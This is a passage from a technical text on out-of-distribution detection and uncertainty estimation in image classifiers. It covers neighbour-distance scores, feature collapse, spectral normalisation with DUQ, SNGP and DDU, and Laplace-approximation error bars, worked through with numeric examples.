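A small k makes the score sensitive to individual training points, while a large k averages over a wider region. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so with k above 500, the k nearest neighbours must include images from more than one class, and the score partly depends on how far apart the classes are.

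If the stored set changes size, k should change in proportion, so that the neighbourhood contains the same share of the data. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of ImageNet's training images, they reduced k from 1,000 to 10. With ordinary training, the average FPR changed only from 54.7% to 54.3%.

The bandwidth has a similar effect in NUQ. Increasing it from 1 to 3 in the six-point example lowers the probability of class A from 0.87 to 0.70, because distant B points gain influence. The larger bandwidth also makes the method much less sensitive to novelty. Moving the input from (0, 0) to (0, 3) would multiply the epistemic term by only 1.28, instead of 9.5.

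Kotelevskii and colleagues choose the bandwidth that gives the best classification accuracy in cross-validation. This tests the class probabilities but not the density, and a bandwidth that works well for one may be poor for the other. One could also check the density on held-out familiar inputs, as with an ordinary Parzen estimate.

As with the Mahalanobis distance, the rejection threshold must be set on held-out data, because the network has fitted the training set. Excluding each training image's zero-distance match with itself doesn't correct for this.

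### Memory and search

Storing the features of all 1.28 million ImageNet training images takes about 10.5 gigabytes, at 2,048 features per image and four bytes per feature. A 1% sample takes about 105 megabytes. Mandelbaum and Weinshall reduced their stored sets to 5% of the original size without loss of performance by selecting representative points instead of sampling at random.

Neighbour searches can be fast. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet test, computing softmax confidence took 7.0 milliseconds per image, and computing the neighbour distance with the full training set took 10.3. With the 1% sample, the extra time was too small to measure. NUQ uses an approximate search that follows links in a graph of nearby points instead of visiting every point, and Kotelevskii and colleagues report processing their ImageNet datasets in about five minutes on an ordinary processor.

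### Mislabelled and duplicated examples

Once training is finished, a wrong label does not affect the distance to the k-th neighbour, but it can strongly affect the other scores. If one of the two nearest A points in the example is mislabelled B, the trust score at (0, 0) falls from 3 to 1, the local-density confidence from 0.84 to 0.58, and NUQ's probability of A from 0.87 to 0.61. With 50 neighbours instead of six, a single error would usually affect the last two scores much less, but the trust score would remain vulnerable because it depends on only the nearest point in each class.

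Jiang and colleagues' filtering step helps with isolated labelling mistakes. A cat labelled "dog" tends to have features far from those of other dogs, so the filter is likely to remove it from the dog class. The filter is less useful against a systematic error, such as hundreds of pictures of one cat breed labelled "dog", because the features of these pictures are close to one another. Their software can also remove points whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours. They did not test this option, and it would have trouble with the same systematic error.

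Duplicates cause the opposite problem for the neighbour distance. Suppose a web-scraped training set contains 50 copies of a grey "image not available" placeholder. With k = 50, the placeholder's score is exactly zero, which makes it look more familiar than any ordinary photograph. Near-duplicates, such as consecutive video frames, have a similar but weaker effect. Both kinds also inflate NUQ's effective number of nearby points, since 50 copies of one image contain no more information than one. Removing duplicates before storing the features avoids both problems. Duplicates shared between the training and held-out sets also need removing, because they make the held-out distances too small, and a threshold set from those distances rejects too many new inputs.

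## When unfamiliar inputs produce familiar features

Distances and density estimates in feature space depend only on the features, so an unfamiliar input that produces the same features as a familiar one gets the same score. Storing more data or estimating the density more accurately does not fix this. The name for this problem, *feature collapse*, comes from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020).

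### How the evidence disappears

In the paper's example, each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, which both follow a standard Gaussian. The label is the sign of x₁, with a few labels flipped at random, so the best classifier ignores x₂. The input (1, 1000) is extremely abnormal because its second coordinate is a thousand standard deviations from the mean.

Suppose a network keeps only the first coordinate, so its single feature is h = x₁ and no calculation on h can recover x₂. The inputs (1, 1000) and (1, 0) then both have the feature 1. Ignoring the flips, the positive class has a mean feature of 0.80 and a variance of 0.36, so both inputs have an unremarkable squared Mahalanobis distance of 0.11. If the features included both coordinates, the squared distance of (1, 1000) would be about a million.

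A second network could keep both coordinates but give x₂ a weight of zero in its final layer. It would produce the same logits as the first network on every input, so test accuracy can't show whether features have collapsed. Training doesn't favour the second network either, because the loss depends only on the logits.

The loss of x₂ matters or not depending on what x₂ measures. If it is a medical measurement, a doctor would want to know about such an abnormal value. If it is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the network should ignore it, even though the training labels could be the same in both cases.

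### Dogs with the features of cats

Li and colleagues produced a collapse with real photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), then tested it on dogs. Fur and legs are enough to tell a cat from a truck, and dogs have both, so training did little to teach the network what distinguishes a dog from a cat. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

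They conclude that feature scores don't measure what the user wants to know, which is whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. The scores measure whether the input's features lie far from those of the training data. The two often go together, but nothing in the training of a classifier ensures that they do.

Switching to the softmax doesn't help when features overlap, because the network calculates its logits from the same features. Softmax predictions are also uncertain for familiar but ambiguous images, such as the many ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues used softmax-based scores to separate these photographs from images outside ImageNet's classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

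### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" to find out how much information the features contain. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar features from foreign ones using labelled examples of both. A real detector would not have the foreign examples. They trained oracles for two ResNets and two Vision Transformers, all trained on ImageNet, using Textures, iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and ImageNet-OOD (classes outside ImageNet's thousand) as the foreign datasets. On held-out images from the harder datasets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. Li and colleagues attribute the oracle's remaining error, one minus its AUROC, to *indistinguishable features* and consider it irreducible.

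A second source of error is *irrelevant features*, which add noise to the distance. To measure this error, they ran a principal component analysis on familiar and foreign features together, which finds the directions along which the combined data vary most. They then computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

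Suppose the ordinary distance has an AUROC of 0.70, the distance with the best directions 0.82 and the oracle 0.90. The total error of 0.30 splits into 0.10 from indistinguishable features, 0.12 from irrelevant features and 0.08 from other causes. For the Vision Transformers, irrelevant features explained nearly all of the gap between the ordinary distance and the oracle.

The 10-point gain is not available in practice, because choosing the directions requires foreign images. The choice also transfers poorly to other datasets. For one Vision Transformer, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist worse. The relative Mahalanobis distance is designed to remove irrelevant directions using only familiar data, but for the Vision Transformers it improved detection of ImageNet-OOD little or not at all.

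The oracle's error is not necessarily irreducible, because the oracle is linear and a nonlinear detector might do better. Suppose familiar inputs have a single feature between −1 and 1, and foreign inputs have values of −5 or 5 equally often. A linear score ranks half of the foreign inputs above the familiar ones and half below, for an AUROC of 0.5, but the distance from zero separates the groups perfectly. Li and colleagues describe the oracle as a proxy for the best possible detector, which is a safer description. Their main argument still holds, since no classifier can separate inputs with identical features.

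Another of their experiments shows that a better density model can be a worse detector. They took the Gaussians used to compute the Mahalanobis distance for a ResNet-50 and gradually replaced the covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. As they did this, the model fitted familiar images less well but became better at detecting ImageNet-OOD.

### Larger networks and extra classes

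A network that learns more features should confuse fewer inputs, and Li and colleagues confirm that larger networks and broader pretraining usually help. But progress on ImageNet-OOD was slow. Even the largest network they tested, a Vision Transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, had an error of over 5% from indistinguishable features. Some of the apparent gains also came from overlap between the pretraining and test data, since networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K did much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from ImageNet-21K.

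One could also add an "anything else" class and train the network to assign unfamiliar images to it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

A related method, *outlier exposure*, keeps the original classes but trains the network to give them equal probabilities on images that belong to none of them. For a CIFAR-10 network, this improved detection of such images on most of the datasets tested. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced images of the known classes, which the network should ideally still recognise.

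Bayesian methods don't avoid the problem either. With more training data, the range of plausible weights narrows and epistemic uncertainty shrinks, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues tested a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks with a Bayesian final layer, and found that it got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training set grew.

### Preserving distances

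Another family of remedies constrains the feature map so that different inputs keep different features. The usual requirement is the *bi-Lipschitz condition*. For every pair of inputs x and x′,

K_L · d(x, x′) ≤ d(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ K_U · d(x, x′),

where d is a distance, usually Euclidean, and K_L and K_U are positive constants.

The lower bound rules out exact collapse because a function that satisfies it never maps two different inputs to the same point, as *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) notes. The upper bound limits how far a small change to the input can move the features. According to *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), this keeps the features from being too sensitive to meaningless changes such as pixel noise.

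In the two-coordinate example, h = x₁ violates the lower bound because (1, 0) and (1, 1000) are 1,000 apart but have identical features. The map h = (x₁, 0.1x₂) satisfies the condition with K_L = 0.1 and K_U = 1. It sends (1, 1000) to (1, 100), far from the training inputs, nearly all of which have a second feature between −0.3 and 0.3.

*Spectral normalisation* helps enforce the condition. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. After each training step, spectral normalisation estimates this norm and, if the estimate exceeds a chosen limit c, scales the matrix down to bring the norm to c. It estimates the norm by *power iteration*, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the most stretched direction. One iteration per training step is usually enough, because the weights change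 slowly.

On its own, spectral normalisation only provides an upper bound on stretching. A matrix that stretches one direction by 4 and shrinks another to 0.5 has a spectral norm of 4. With c = 1, normalising changes the factors to 1 and 0.125, so the second direction shrinks even more.

The lower bound comes from *residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output, so that a block computes x + g(x). If g multiplies distances by at most α, two inputs a distance D apart end up between D − αD and D + αD apart. With α = 0.5, each block multiplies distances by between 0.5 and 1.5. Over ten blocks, the guarantee weakens to a multiplier between about 0.001 and 58.

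The lower bound disappears when α reaches 1. For example, g(x) = −x has α = 1 and makes the block output zero for every input.

### DUQ and SNGP

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), the method that van Amersfoort and colleagues propose, replaces the softmax with distances to class centres. Each class c has a matrix W_c and a centre e_c with n entries, and its score is

K_c = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)),

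where σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The network predicts the class with the highest score, and a low highest score indicates uncertainty. If nσ² = 1, squared distances of 0.2 and 8 give scores of 0.90 and 0.02. The scores don't have to add up to one, so an input far from every centre can score close to zero for all classes.

During training, each score serves as the probability in a separate yes-or-no prediction for its class, and the centres follow a moving average of the features of their own classes. To discourage collapse, DUQ adds a penalty to the loss:

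λ (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)².

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how quickly the sum of the scores changes with the input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is two-sided, so it discourages gradients that are too small as well as too large. A one-sided penalty would allow a constant function, which ignores its input. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested both on "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. With the two-sided penalty, DUQ was certain only near the training points, while the one-sided penalty gave much worse results.

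They admit their explanation of this success is speculative, because the penalty has no effect in directions at right angles to the gradient. In the two-coordinate example, the sum of the scores could change at a rate of 1 with x₁ and not at all with x₂. The penalty would then be zero, even though the network ignores x₂.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) presents SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), which applies spectral normalisation to the hidden layers and replaces the final layer with an approximate *Gaussian process*. A Gaussian process treats the function to be learned as random, with similar values at nearby points. Far from the training data, the labels give no information about the function, so its variance stays high.

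To keep the computation manageable, SNGP passes the features through many cosine functions with fixed random weights and trains only a linear layer on top. A matrix, updated at every training step, records which combinations of cosine values the training images produce. An input with an unusual combination gets a high variance. As with DUQ, prediction needs only one pass through one network.

A Gaussian process cannot flag an unfamiliar input if the network has already given it the same features as training data. On the two moons dataset, *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) found that a Gaussian process on top of an unconstrained network had low uncertainty even far from the training data. When the network had residual connections and spectral normalisation, the uncertainty was close to ideal. The paper also notes that SNGP does not constrain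 batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales features and can also stretch distances.

### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

DDU, short for *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, combines constrained features with a simple density estimate. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether DUQ and SNGP need their special output layers at all. Their method has four steps:

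1. Train an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation.
2. Run the training images through it once, and compute the mean μ_c, the covariance Σ_c and the share π_c of each class.
3. For a new input with features h, compute the density q(h) = Σ_c π_c N(h; μ_c, Σ_c) and the entropy of the softmax probabilities.
4. If the density is low, treat the input as OOD. Otherwise, use the entropy to decide whether it is ambiguous.

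They also made two small changes to the network. Where a standard ResNet shrinks the image, its shortcut uses only one pixel in every 2 × 2 patch, so they made the shortcut average all four. They replaced the ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which lets a small fraction of each negative value through.

The earlier example with class means (0, 0) and (6, 0) shows how the two outputs work together. The variances are 4 and 1/4, and the classes are equally common.

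| Features | Density | Softmax entropy | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.080 | 0.09 bits | Familiar and clear |
| (3, 0) | 0.052 | 1 bit | Familiar but ambiguous |
| (0, 3) | 10⁻⁹ | 0.09 bits | Unfamiliar |

The feature density represents epistemic uncertainty, and the softmax entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues keep the softmax because the Gaussians that best describe the features generally don't give the best class probabilities. One can also calibrate the softmax with a temperature without affecting the density.

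The paper sets the density threshold so that about 1% of the training images fall below it. Held-out images would be safer, for the reasons given for the other distances. Anyone copying the method should check the direction of the comparison, because the paper's short code listing flags inputs with high density instead of low density.

### How well DDU works

Mukhoti and colleagues compared the methods on a Wide-ResNet and averaged the results over 25 runs. The table gives AUROCs, with the training data first in each heading. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs from ImageNet classes. DUQ has no CIFAR-100 results because its training did not converge with 100 classes.

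| Method | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100, house numbers | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.774 | 0.815 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.789 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.875 | 0.831 |
| Five networks, entropy of average | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.830 |

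DDU was the best single-network method on every pair and roughly matched five separately trained networks. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.0%, the same as the ordinary network's.

DDU performed much less well on ImageNet-O, whose images were selected to fool an ImageNet classifier. With a ResNet-50, its AUROC was 0.594, compared with 0.507 for softmax entropy.

Ambiguous images show more clearly why two outputs are useful. Mukhoti and colleagues mixed ordinary MNIST digits with artificial ones that could pass for two different digits, and used pictures of clothing as foreign data. Softmax entropy separated the clothing from the digits with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.84 for all three networks, because it was high for many ambiguous digits too. Feature density had an AUROC of 0.714 for LeNet, an early image network; 0.890 for VGG-16, which has no residual connections; and 0.999 for a ResNet-18 with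 spectral normalisation.

They also used DDU for *active learning*, in which a score decides which unlabelled examples people should label next. On ordinary digits, the network reached 90% accuracy with 160 labels when examples were selected by density, and with 245 when they were selected by softmax entropy. When the pool held 60,000 ambiguous digits and 1,000 clear ones, selecting by density led to 70% accuracy with 240 labels. Accuracy never rose above about 50% with softmax entropy, because this method kept selecting ambiguous digits from which the network learned little.

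These results don't show that the constraint is responsible for the performance. The next table uses the same kind of Wide-ResNet to separate the effect of spectral normalisation from that of the density score.

| Training and score | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-100, house numbers | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.774 | 0.815 |
| Ordinary, density | 0.961 | 0.875 | 0.781 |
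| Spectral normalisation, softmax entropy | 0.941 | 0.854 | 0.826 |
| Spectral normalisation, density | 0.979 | 0.875 | 0.831 |

For CIFAR-100 and house numbers, spectral normalisation did not change the AUROC of the density score but raised that of softmax entropy by 0.08. For Tiny ImageNet, it raised the AUROC of the density score by 0.05, and without it, the density score did worse than the softmax.

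Mukhoti and colleagues suspect that residual connections matter more than spectral normalisation. Density worked less well with VGG-16, which has no residual connections, and normalising that network hardly helped. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because VGG-16 is also less accurate and differs in other ways. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) also concluded, from separate tests, that residual connections matter more. It examined another remedy too, training the network to reconstruct its input from the features, and found that some features could still collapse completely.

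### What the condition does not guarantee

Most image classifiers cannot satisfy the strict bi-Lipschitz condition across all possible images. A continuous function that maps every possible image with 3,072 colour values to 512 features must give some different images the same features. The condition could still hold on the much smaller set of realistic images, but nobody has a complete description of that set.

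For their digit experiments, Mukhoti and colleagues used cross-validation to choose a limit of c = 3 for each layer, but the argument for residual connections needs a factor below 1, so it provides no lower bound for these networks. Their good results are evidence that the features kept useful information, but the argument doesn't guarantee those results.

Even if the condition holds perfectly, an unfamiliar input can land in a dense region between familiar ones, because the lower bound only keeps different inputs apart. For example, the function that returns its input unchanged satisfies the condition with K_L = K_U = 1. Density estimation in its feature space is density estimation on raw pixels, and that approach gave images of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10's own images.

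The condition also depends on the choice of distance. With pixel values between 0 and 1, brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 moves it a Euclidean distance of 5.5. Changing every value in a 6 × 6 patch by 0.5 moves it only 5.2, although the patch could contain the one detail that distinguishes a new kind of object. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) therefore states the condition in terms of *semantic* distance, meaning differences in what the images show. Semantic distance is closer to what people want, but there is no formula for it.

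Preserving pixel distances can also make classification harder. A good classifier should ignore changes in brightness, but this constraint forces it to represent them.

*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) raises a separate objection to the upper bound, K_U. It uses a theorem about Gaussian inputs to argue that a small K_U concentrates the features around their mean and so makes collapse worse. This doesn't follow in general, because multiplying every feature by 0.1 concentrates the features without losing information. A small K_U does harm if it shrinks the informative directions more than the others.

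### Uncertainty under gradual shift

Most tests of these methods use two clearly different datasets. In practice, conditions often change gradually, for example when a camera lens gets dirty, and the user wants uncertainty to rise as accuracy falls. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether it does for DUQ, SNGP, DDU and several related methods. They use "calibration" to mean how well uncertainty tracks the network's performance, which is broader than agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

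They applied increasingly strong corruptions to images and tested *semantic segmentation*, in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene. They used a driving simulator to create more realistic changes. The methods worked on these larger tasks and detected OOD data well, but their uncertainty tracked performance poorly under both artificial and realistic shifts. The strength of some training constraints was only weakly related to detection or calibration.

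Good detection and poor tracking are compatible, because a detector can recognise fog without any information about how well the classifier copes with it.

### Pulling features towards class centres

*Centre loss* is a training term that makes classes compact by penalising the distance between an input's features and the centre of its class. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (May 2026) reports that, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, centre loss improved classification accuracy but lowered the average AUROC for detecting foreign data from 0.948 to 0.937, even though compact classes might seem ideal for a score based on distance.

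The paper's explanation is that overly tight clusters reduce the gaps between classes and distort the covariance. Shrinking all the features equally leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged, so compactness alone can't be the cause. But if training removes the variation within a class, it may also remove the differences that would distinguish an unfamiliar image from that class. In the extreme case, all images that the network classifies as cats, including any images of dogs, have exactly the same features.

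The result is suggestive, but the difference is only 0.012 and all the experiments use CIFAR-10. The detector also combines several scores using a small network trained on 5,000 images of house numbers. Other images of house numbers made up one of the three test sets, so the averages overstate how well the method would detect unknown data.

It also conflicts with the results for neighbour-based scores, which improved when training pulled features of the same class together. Those training methods also pushed different classes apart, whereas centre loss only pulls features of the same class together. That difference may explain the conflicting results, but nobody tested this directly in these papers.

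### Known shifts and likely errors

The case against feature scores is strongest when nothing is known about the foreign inputs. But the operator of a factory camera, for example, may know that the likely problems are blur, poor lighting and a dirty lens, and can collect examples of each. Choosing the feature directions using these examples could achieve part of the gain of over 10 points that Li and colleagues obtained with foreign data. Adding an "anything else" class also becomes reasonable.

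In *Confidence-Filtered Relevance (CFR)*, Emam and Roscher (2025) trained a Vision Transformer to tell natural from human-influenced landscapes in satellite images. They treated images whose features were far from both class means as uncertain, and removed them. The most uncertain images often showed clouds, bare rock or open water. They then calculated how much each type of land cover contributed to a "natural" prediction, and compared the results with an established index of human influence. The correlation was 0.60 with all the images and 0.91 with the most confident 30%. This suggests that the filter removed unhelpful images, but it doesn't show whether the filter found classification errors, which were rare (the classifier was 99% accurate).

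Missing an unfamiliar input may also do no harm if the goal is to predict errors and the classifier labels the input correctly. The classifier can still be right when the change leaves the correct label intact, as a new background does, but not when the input belongs to a new class. For example, a network trained only to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks mislabels every dog. Even for ordinary errors, feature density may add little, since DDU and the plain softmax gave almost the same accuracy after rejection in tests by Hofman and colleagues.

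One can test for particular kinds of collapse by withholding known data from training, as with Bishop's novelty rule. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* suggests removing data with a chosen feature, retraining the network and checking how it represents the removed data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained without dogs, a low AUROC for detecting dogs as unfamiliar would reveal their overlap with cats before anyone relied on the detector.

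## Error bars from a Gaussian approximation to the posterior

Distance and density scores compare a new input with the training data, while a Bayesian score measures how well the training data determine the network's prediction. Many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, but ordinary training keeps only one of them. MacKay (1992), in *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, argued that a classifier should average its predictions over all the plausible settings, and he proposed an approximation to this average that takes little compute. Averaging changes the prediction little when the plausible settings give similar predictions for an input, and makes it less confident than the trained network's when they give different ones.

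### The calculation

With two classes, a network needs only one logit a, the difference between the two class scores. The probability of the first class is f(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). Training usually minimises

M(w) = −Σₙ log P(yₙ | xₙ, w) + (α/2) ‖w‖²,

where w contains all the weights and yₙ is the label of training input xₙ. The first term measures how badly the network fits the labels. The second term, known as weight decay, penalises large weights.

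M also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose the *prior*, the distribution assumed for each weight before seeing any data, is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/α. By Bayes' theorem, the *posterior*, the distribution over weights after taking the training data into account, is then proportional to exp(−M(w)). The trained weights w* minimise M, so they lie at a peak of the posterior.

Averaging exactly over the posterior of a large network is infeasible. The *Laplace approximation* replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. Near w*,

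M(w) ≈ M(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ A (w − w*),

where A is the matrix of second derivatives of M at w*. The expansion has no first-order term because the slope is zero at a minimum. The posterior is therefore approximately a Gaussian with mean w* and covariance A⁻¹. For a single weight, a curvature of 25 gives a variance of 1/25, or a standard deviation of 0.2.

The next step carries this uncertainty over to the logit. Let g be the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights, computed for the new input. If the network is roughly linear in its weights near w*, then changing the weights to w changes the logit by gᵀ(w − w*). The logit then follows a Gaussian whose mean is the trained network's own logit a and whose variance is

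s² = gᵀ A⁻¹ g.

The last step averages f over this Gaussian. The integral has no simple formula, but f closely resembles a cumulative Gaussian curve, for which the integral does have one. This gives

P(first class | x, data) ≈ f(κa), with κ = 1/√(1 + πs²/8).

MacKay calls the result a *moderated* output.

### Two inputs with the same logit

Suppose a network has two weights, and A is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so the data determine the first weight much better than the second. Two inputs each have a logit of 3, or a plain probability of 95.3%. The first input has gradient (7, 0.1), so its logit depends mostly on the well-determined weight, and s² = 49/100 + 0.01/1 = 0.5. The second input has gradient (0, 4), so s² = 16/1 = 16.

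| Logit variance s² | κ | κa | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain output) | 1 | 3 | 95.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.914 | 2.74 | 94.0% |
| 16 | 0.371 | 1.11 | 75.2% |

The second probability falls so far because f is nearly flat above 3. Raising the logit by one standard deviation, to 7, adds less than five points to the probability, bringing it to 99.9%, while lowering it by one standard deviation, to −1, cuts the probability to 27%. Temperature scaling would give both inputs the same probability.

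Moderation does not change the predicted class, so it does not affect accuracy. Since κ is always positive, κa has the same sign as a, and the probability stays on the same side of 50%.

The moderated probability still mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. An input with a logit of 0 gets a probability of 50% whether s² is 0 or 1,000. Someone who wants to measure epistemic uncertainty alone should use s² itself.

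### When moderation helps

MacKay reports that moderating the outputs improved performance. It does not have to help every network, however.

The usual test measure, the average of −log p for the correct class, shows why. For the input with s² = 16, moderation raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.28 if the prediction is right and lowers it from 3.05 to 1.40 if the prediction is wrong. Moderation therefore lowers the average loss only if such predictions are wrong more than about 12% of the time. A network that happens to be right more often than its error bars suggest will have a lower loss without them.

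*Moderating the Outputs of Support Vector Machine Classifiers* (Kwok, 1999) applied the same idea to support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin. On an artificial problem with 500 training points, the unmoderated outputs stayed near certainty far from the data, while the moderated ones became less certain. On a task of sorting news stories into financial topics, performance averaged over topics was 72.0% both with and without moderation, because the variance was too small to matter for most topics. The variance was clearly smaller for topics with more training documents.

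### Error bars as distances in feature space

The calculation becomes much simpler if only the last layer's weights are uncertain and the rest of the network stays fixed. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analyse this version alongside the full one. The logit is then a weighted sum of the features h, so its gradient is h itself, and

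A = αI + Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ) hₙhₙᵀ and s² = hᵀ A⁻¹ h.

Here pₙ is the probability that the network gives to the first class for training input n, and each h includes an extra entry of 1 for the bias.

The formula for s² has the same form as a squared Mahalanobis distance, with A in place of the covariance. Suppose that pₙ(1 − pₙ) had the same value c for all N training inputs and that the prior were very weak. Then

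s² = (1 + d₀²) / (cN),

where d₀² is the squared Mahalanobis distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the features regardless of class. This is the same background distance that the relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts. A last-layer error bar is therefore close to a distance score, but it differs in two ways. Training inputs near the decision boundary count for more, since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and only 0.01 at p = 0.99. And s² shrinks as the training set grows, whereas the Mahalanobis distance does not.

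The earlier example with class means (0, 0) and (6, 0) shows how much the second difference matters. The features have variances 4 and 1/4, and the logit depends only on the first feature. The next table uses a prior variance of 1, features measured from the midpoint (3, 0), and the expected value of the sum over training inputs. At both (0, 3) and (0, 300), the plain probability of the first class is 0.989.

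| Training inputs | s² at (0, 3) | Moderated probability at (0, 3) | Moderated probability at (0, 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 0.930 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.981 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.085 | 0.988 | 0.57 |

The squared Mahalanobis distance of (0, 3) is 36 in every row, but with 10,000 training inputs, moderation hardly changes the predicted probability. The small error bar is justified because, with that much data, the second feature's weight must be close to zero, so an unusual value of that feature should barely affect a linear classifier's output. But the error bar is then of little use for detecting that the input is unusual. Li and colleagues similarly found that a classifier with a Bayesian final layer got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as its training set grew.

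The last-layer version depends only on the features, so it also cannot detect feature collapse, but a version that treats every weight as uncertain sometimes can. For example, the earlier network that ignores its second input coordinate has the logit u(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂), with trained weights u = 1 and v₂ = 0. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) have identical features, but the logit's gradient with respect to v₂ is u·x₂, which is 0 for the first input and 1,000 for the second. With 1,000 training inputs, an average p(1 − p) of 0.1 and α = 1, the curvature for v₂ is 101, so uncertainty in v₂ adds 1000²/101, or about 9,900, to the second input's s².

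The data show that v₂ is near zero, but not that it is exactly zero, so setting x₂ = 1,000 magnifies the remaining uncertainty and produces a large error bar. This would happen even if x₂ were something irrelevant, such as the temperature on a distant planet, as long as the network contained an uncertain weight linking x₂ to the output.

### Making the matrix small enough

MacKay computed A⁻¹ explicitly in *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* and found that this took little time for networks with a few hundred weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its A would have more than 10¹⁴ entries. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) reviews ways to reduce this number and provides software for them.

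For a deep network, the matrix of exact second derivatives, A, can also have negative eigenvalues, and then A⁻¹ is not a valid covariance. The usual replacement is the *generalised Gauss–Newton* matrix. With two classes it is αI + Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ) gₙgₙᵀ, which has only positive eigenvalues and needs only first derivatives of the network. For a last-layer approximation it equals the exact matrix.

The simplest way to save memory is to treat only the last layer as uncertain. With 512 features and ten classes, the last layer has 5,130 weights including biases, and A has 26 million entries, which is manageable. But with 2,048 features and ImageNet's thousand classes, A has about four trillion entries even for the last layer alone.

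A *diagonal* approximation keeps only the diagonal entries of the curvature matrix, so it needs one number per weight. It ignores how errors in different weights can offset each other. Suppose two weights have a curvature matrix with rows (100, 99) and (99, 100). The data determine their sum well but their difference badly. An input with gradient (1, 1) has s² = 0.01, and one with gradient (1, −1) has s² = 2. The diagonal version gives 0.02 for both, which understates the larger variance a hundredfold.

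A *Kronecker-factored* approximation lies between these two. For a pair of weights in the same layer, the curvature is an average over training inputs of the product of two factors, one that depends on the layer's inputs and one that depends on how the loss responds to the layer's outputs. The approximation replaces the average of the product with the product of the averages, which is exact if the factors are uncorrelated. For the ImageNet layer, it stores a 2,049 × 2,049 matrix and a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, about five million entries.

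Daxberger and colleagues compared most of the combinations on small image datasets. Diagonal versions did much worse than Kronecker-factored ones. When added to an already trained network, a last-layer approximation usually did better than one over all the weights and needed less computation. Their software therefore defaults to a Kronecker-factored last-layer approximation, which added almost no time to training or prediction.

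Kristiadi and colleagues give timings for CIFAR-10. The prediction times cover the whole test set.

| Method | Time to fit | Time to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | 1.2 s |
| Last layer | 23.0 s | 1.7 s |
| All layers, diagonal | 22.9 s | 100.0 s |
| All layers, Kronecker-factored | 78.1 s | 151.0 s |

The all-layer versions were slow mainly because they averaged the predictions of 20 networks with weights drawn from the Gaussian.

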